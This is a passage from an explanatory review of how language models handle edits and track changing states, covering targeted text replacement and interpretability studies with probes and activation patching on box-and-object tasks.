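Models had little trouble updating sentences that repeat the number or use a standard label such as "medium-scale". They did worse when the wording was less direct, such as a description of a benchmark as "neither tiny nor sprawling". The best of five systems updated 70.5% of these less direct sentences correctly, and the worst updated 14.8%. A simple program that edited only the sentences stating the old value updated 4.1% of all the sentences that depended on that value.

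Telling a model to preserve as much as possible could make this problem worse. The instruction helped in Zhu and colleagues' test because every bug could be fixed locally. In a paper or a contract, the model first has to work out which other passages depend on the edit.

### Rewriting the page or replacing one line

When a model rewrites a whole document to make an edit, it has to copy every line that should stay the same, and even rare copying errors add up over many rewrites. Suppose a contract has 400 lines, each edit changes the same one line, and the model copies each of the others correctly 99.99% of the time. If its errors are independent, the other 399 lines will all be intact about 96% of the time after one rewrite, but only about 45% of the time after 20.

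With targeted replacement, the model instead names the passage to change and supplies the new text, and an ordinary program makes the substitution. For the contract, the instruction might be:

```
find:      deliver on 3 May
replace:   deliver on 10 May
```

The setup guarantees that the other 399 lines stay the same, however many edits follow. As with state-difference prediction, the fact that they are unchanged is therefore no evidence about the model.

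The model can still name the wrong passage. If "30 days" appears in both the payment clause and the termination clause, the program needs enough surrounding text to identify the right one. *PatchWrite* (2026), a system for revising papers drafted by AI, avoids this ambiguity by numbering the lines and having the model specify which range to replace. It then checks that the paper still compiles and that the patch adds no invented citations or unsupported numbers. In tests with qwen3.7-plus, patches for broken formulas always passed these checks, but some didn't restore the correct formula.

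Targeted replacement also does little to prevent over-editing. A model can still add 60 lines of input checks by naming the whole function as the passage to replace. The method protects only the text outside that passage, so it helps less when the passage is large.

The opposite mistake is to leave a passage unchanged when it should change. In one of Kruthof's editing formats, the model returns only the sentences it has rewritten. This protects unrelated sentences, but it also preserves any "medium-scale" that the model overlooks. *LEDGER* (2026) tries to find such passages by recording which parts of a document depend on one another. When someone edits a figure's caption, for example, the system has to identify the paragraphs that refer to the figure.

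Some edits, such as splitting the Hack Club ledger, move nearly every line, so replacing one passage at a time would be clumsy. Instead, the model could assign a category to each entry and let a program move the entries into the right files. The model might still choose the wrong category, such as printing for the juice, but it couldn't change the price of the stickers from 25 to 52 because it wouldn't have to write out the price.

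## How do models work out the current state internally?

Suppose a story puts a bell in Box 1, nobody touches the box, and a model correctly answers that the box still contains the bell. The model may have updated a record of every box as it processed the story, or it may have retrieved the contents of Box 1 only when the question named that box. Both methods give the same answer, so to find out which one the model used, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes along the way.

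### Reading activations and changing them

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called an activation, and each layer revises it. Attention copies information between positions, so the activation for "Box 1" can also carry information about the bell.

A linear probe is a formula for reading one fact from an activation:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the numbers in the activation, and the w's and b are constants. A positive score might mean that the bell is in Box 1, and a negative score that it isn't. To find the constants, researchers run the model on many texts for which they know the answer and adjust the constants, but not the model, until the formula is usually right. Then they test it on new texts. They keep the formula simple so that it can detect only facts the model has already worked out.

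Even if the probe scores high, it may have detected only the initial contents of the box, so we need to compare its score with the copy baseline. The model also might not use the information that the probe detects.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a particular activation affects a model's answer. They run the model on two texts, one that puts a bell in Box 1 and one that puts a drum there. They record an activation from the drum text and insert it at the same place while the model processes the bell text. If the model now answers that Box 1 contains a drum, the activation at that place affects the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably gets it from somewhere else.

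### Early evidence for a stored state

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used both methods on T5 and BART. Kim and Schuster later traced the 75% accuracy of its beaker probe mostly to copying. Even an untrained network with random weights gave 64.9%, slightly above the copy baseline of 62.7%. But the activations did contain some information about changes. The probe on T5 got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases, which copying never did. In a text game, the probe recovered the complete state 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for copying.

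The intervention used two texts with the same opening description. The first beaker was then emptied in one text, and the second beaker in the other. Li, Nye and Andreas took T5's activations from the first text and replaced those for the second beaker's description with the ones from the other text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated next were consistent with both being empty, including instructions that left both alone. With the unmixed activations from the two texts, the figures were 37.9% and 29.1%. The replacement also had little effect on what T5 had stored about the first beaker, since 86.8% of its instructions were still consistent with that beaker being empty, compared with 93.0% before.

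This is good evidence that T5 stored something about each beaker and used it. However, the part of T5 that reads the text takes in all of it at once, so the activations for a beaker's opening description can reflect what happens to the beaker later. Most current models read from left to right, so they can't revise the activations for the opening description when they reach "drain the second beaker".

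Another early result came from Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A record of a game lists only where players put their discs, so a reader has to work out the flips. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* describes a 2023 study in which researchers trained a GPT model on such records and then recovered the board from its activations. The model had therefore picked up many changes that the text never stated. But it was trained on a single game, and it may have approximated the board with a large collection of heuristics, a possibility that Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) raise in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*

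Toshniwal was more sceptical of probes. Models did worse on tests of their predictions than on probes, which suggested that they either didn't capture the state or didn't use it.

### Looking up a fact when the question arrives

Later studies examined how a left-to-right model connects an object with its box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal label, called a binding ID. If researchers replace the activation for one object with the activation for another object with the same ID, the model answers as if the second object had been in the text all along.

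Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the look-up in Llama 7B. They used a version of the boxes task with no operations, in which the text might state that the apple is in Box F and then ask what Box F contains. They found 72 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, working in four stages:

1. Where the text first mentions Box F, heads collect information about the phrase, including its position in the text.
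2. Where the question mentions Box F, heads look back to the first mention and fetch that information.
3. At the last word of the question, heads fetch it from the box's label.
4. Other heads use the position to find "apple" and copy it into the answer.

With the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages, the model was right 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The first three stages carry the object's position in the text, and the word "apple" comes in only at the end.

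The 66% score is low for a task in which nothing changes. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the same model answered correctly about 98% of the time for untouched boxes. Their question repeated the wording of the opening description ("Box F contains the apple"), while Prakash and colleagues reversed the wording so that the model couldn't find the answer by matching phrases. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that some of the early success on untouched boxes came from matching words.

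In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a similar look-up appears in a much larger model, Llama 3 70B. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first:

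| Where they inserted the activation | The model's answer to the first story |
|---|---|
| No insertion | coffee |
| Layers 34 to 52 | beer |
| After layer 56 | tea |

Because "beer" isn't the right answer to either story, the activation in the middle layers must carry something like "the drink mentioned first", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. The model retrieves the drink itself only later. All 80 pairs of stories in this test showed the same pattern.

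Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest why training might produce this method. A model processes the text before it reaches the question, so it can mark each fact for later retrieval instead of preparing an answer to every possible question. An untouched fact then needs no further processing, because it remains available where the text stated it. But in both studies, no fact changed after the text stated it, so neither study explains how a model handles a statement that is no longer true.

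### Combining changes without simulating every step

Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes to work out the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements. The models learned one of two methods, and neither seemed to involve applying the rearrangements one at a time, as a person probably would.

The first is the pairwise method that theory had already suggested, in which each layer combines twice as many rearrangements as the one before. Suppose someone swaps the first two of three objects, then the last two, and then repeats both swaps. Each pair of swaps moves the first object to the end. The model can combine these two moves to turn ABC into CAB without working out the order after the first or third swap.

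In the second method, the model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. With three objects, for example, an even number of swaps can produce only three of the six orders, and an odd number produces the others. The model then combines rearrangements, as in the first method, to find which of the remaining orders is correct.

Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the methods partly by restoring activations for the beginning of a sequence, one layer at a time. The opening stretch that no longer affected the answer grew exponentially with depth, which fits combining neighbours but not working through the sequence step by step. In some models, a probe could also detect whether the total was odd or even well before it could detect the order.

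Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and changing only the order of the training examples could change the result. Models that learned the first method were generally more accurate on longer sequences, but the accuracy of both kinds fell steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to the length of their training sequences.

This shows that a transformer can track changes without simulating each intermediate state, but it is little evidence of whether models have an inertia default. Each rearrangement determines where every object goes, including the objects that stay put, so the task never requires assuming that an unmentioned object stayed where it was. Li, Guo and Andreas also leave open whether models use these methods for situations described in ordinary language.

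### No running record of all the boxes

Tang and colleagues studied this question in 2026 with the boxes task, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, using Llama 3.1 70B as a check. Each prompt ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and they trained two sets of probes on the activation at the last word. One set read the location of every object, and the other read only whether each object was in the box named at the end of the prompt.

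For objects the text had mentioned, accuracy stayed below 0.3 for the locations of all objects, where random guessing would give about 0.12, but reached nearly 0.9 for the contents of the named box, where guessing would give about 0.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts when the question arrives rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probe works. Most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, so a probe that always answered "no" would also do well. The probe identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects it identified were there. Earlier in the text, at the box number in each operation, a similar probe had an accuracy of 88%, but only 13% of the objects it identified were in the box. So the contents of the named box are much easier to read at the end, but even there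 the probe recovers them only roughly.

Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model updates the named box one operation at a time, in successive layers, after reading the question. If it did, probes for the box's earlier contents should have worked best in earlier layers, but the results showed no such order. They suspect that their result differs from that of Li, Guo and Andreas because the boxes task names every object that moves, so a model can use the relevant mentions directly.

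A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form or spread over many tokens. Tang and colleagues tried several other positions near the end of the text and none worked better, but this doesn't rule out a record in another form. The probe for all locations also did better than guessing. The evidence is therefore strong that models don't keep a neat list of boxes at the end of the text, but weaker that they keep no running record of any kind.

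### A tag that removes an object everywhere

A model can treat a sentence that puts an object into a box much like another line of the opening description. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B handled the two similarly, using the same part of its activations to pass along the object's position. Removing an object is harder because the text still contains the old statement that the object is in the box, and some mechanism must stop the model from retrieving it.

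In one experiment, adding a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 1" raised the model's scores for most of the objects in the text as possible next words. The apple's score rose less, so it fell behind the others. This happened even when the question was about another box, though the effect was weaker.

They then trained probes to read whether an object had never been in a box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In the sentence about the removal, the probes could read this "remove tag" from both the object's name and the box number.

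An intervention showed that the copy of the tag at the word "apple" mattered more than the copy at the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at "apple" in an early layer, the model listed the apple again and usually kept the other objects in its answer. Erasing the tag at the box number did not make the model list the apple again. The tag that affects the answer is therefore attached to the apple alone and doesn't specify a box.

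This makes no difference in the standard task because there is only one apple, so removing it from Box 1 also removes it from the world.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

If the tag suppresses an object everywhere, the model should fail when the object should still be in another box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples for each of three such cases. The last two columns show how often the models wrongly left the object out.

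| Case | Example | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | hat | 84% | 49% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | A pill is in Box 0, and a jar and a pill are in Box 3. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | jar, pill | 56% | 27% |
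| Object removed and added again | The apple is in Box 0 and the peach is in Box 1. Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | apple, peach | 62% | 1% |

The first two failures are persistence errors, because the contents of Box 3 did not change. The third is an update error, because the model does not track that the peach is now in Box 0.

Some of these failures could just reflect a weak model, since CodeLlama-13B makes many mistakes on ordinary removals too. But after ordinary removals, it left out only about 17% of the objects it should have listed. The rates in the table are much higher, and they occur where the tag predicts them.

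The hat is the least convincing case because an instruction to remove it from Box 0 presupposes that it is there. A reader who knows that the hat is in Box 3 might conclude that the speaker named the wrong box, or that someone had moved the hat without mentioning it. Either way, the reader could reasonably omit the hat from Box 3's contents. The two pills don't raise this problem because one of them is in Box 0, so the rates of 56% and 27% are better estimates of how often a removal damages an unrelated fact.

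The peach example shows that the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, uses more than a simple tag. A model that suppressed every mention of a removed object should fail when the object returns, but this one almost never did. It evidently took account of the later sentence that put the peach in Box 0, although it still often omitted a second pill.

Tang and colleagues also tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag from the object's name in the sentence about the removal. If the tag caused the failures, the model should then list the object again.

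| Failures repaired | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't hold the object | 66% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and added again | 24% | 50% |

These figures are for whichever single layer worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic. The 50% for the larger model means very little, because there were only about three failures to repair. The other repairs for the first two cases are the strongest evidence that the tag causes the failures, since erasing it usually brought back an object that should never have disappeared. The peach was harder to recover in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model also has to work out which of the two operations came last.

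### How far does this apply to other models?

The experiments covered fairly old, open models that had to answer immediately, without solved examples. Examples make a large difference. After one operation on the box in question, Llama 3.1 70B correctly listed the box's full contents 28.8% of the time without examples and 91.3% with two examples. Some of the errors without examples came from failing to answer "nothing" for an empty box, so they don't necessarily reflect poor tracking.

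Tang and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of scores with solved examples in several families of models. In most of them, removing an object from another box still lowered the object's score, but removing it from the box in the question lowered it more. The models thus have some information about which box an object left, although in CodeLlama-13B it was too weak to prevent the failures. In that model, the examples also seemed to change how a removal affected nearby boxes, so the mechanism may differ with and without them.

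Written reasoning could make a bigger difference. If a model lists the contents of the boxes after every operation, the tag only has to work until the model writes the next list. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason written steps help. They didn't test reasoning models, so we don't know whether the three failures still occur in the frontier systems of 2026.

### Why an untouched object stays in the answer

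According to Tang and colleagues, the bell stays in the answer about Box 1 because the look-up finds it and nothing suppresses it. The model doesn't need a separate step to infer that the bell hasn't moved. A STRIPS program also keeps whatever it doesn't delete, but it deletes a particular fact, such as "the pill is in Box 0". The tag in CodeLlama-13B applies to "pill", so it can also remove a pill from Box 3.

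If this is right, a model's accuracy on an untouched object should depend less on the number of operations than on whether one of them names an object of the same kind. Removing a book, a clock and a guitar from other boxes should have little effect on the model's answer about a pill in Box 3, while removing a single pill from Box 0 could make the model leave out the one in Box 3. A tester could check this by keeping the story's length fixed and changing only the name of the removed object.

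The same mechanism could make a model miss an object's move. In Kim and Schuster's version with unlisted contents, the sentence about the move doesn't name the tea, so a tag has no word to attach to. A model that relied only on such tags would keep the tea in its old box. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would help explain why accuracy fell on that version.

A model can also omit an untouched object because its look-up goes wrong. When Tang and colleagues erased the signal that marked a newly added object as present, CodeLlama-13B often stopped listing the box's original, untouched object as well. In about 80% of these errors, it named an object one position away from the right one in the text. A missing bell could therefore mean that the model suppressed "bell" or that its look-up went to the wrong place. Erasing the remove tag would fix only the first of these errors.
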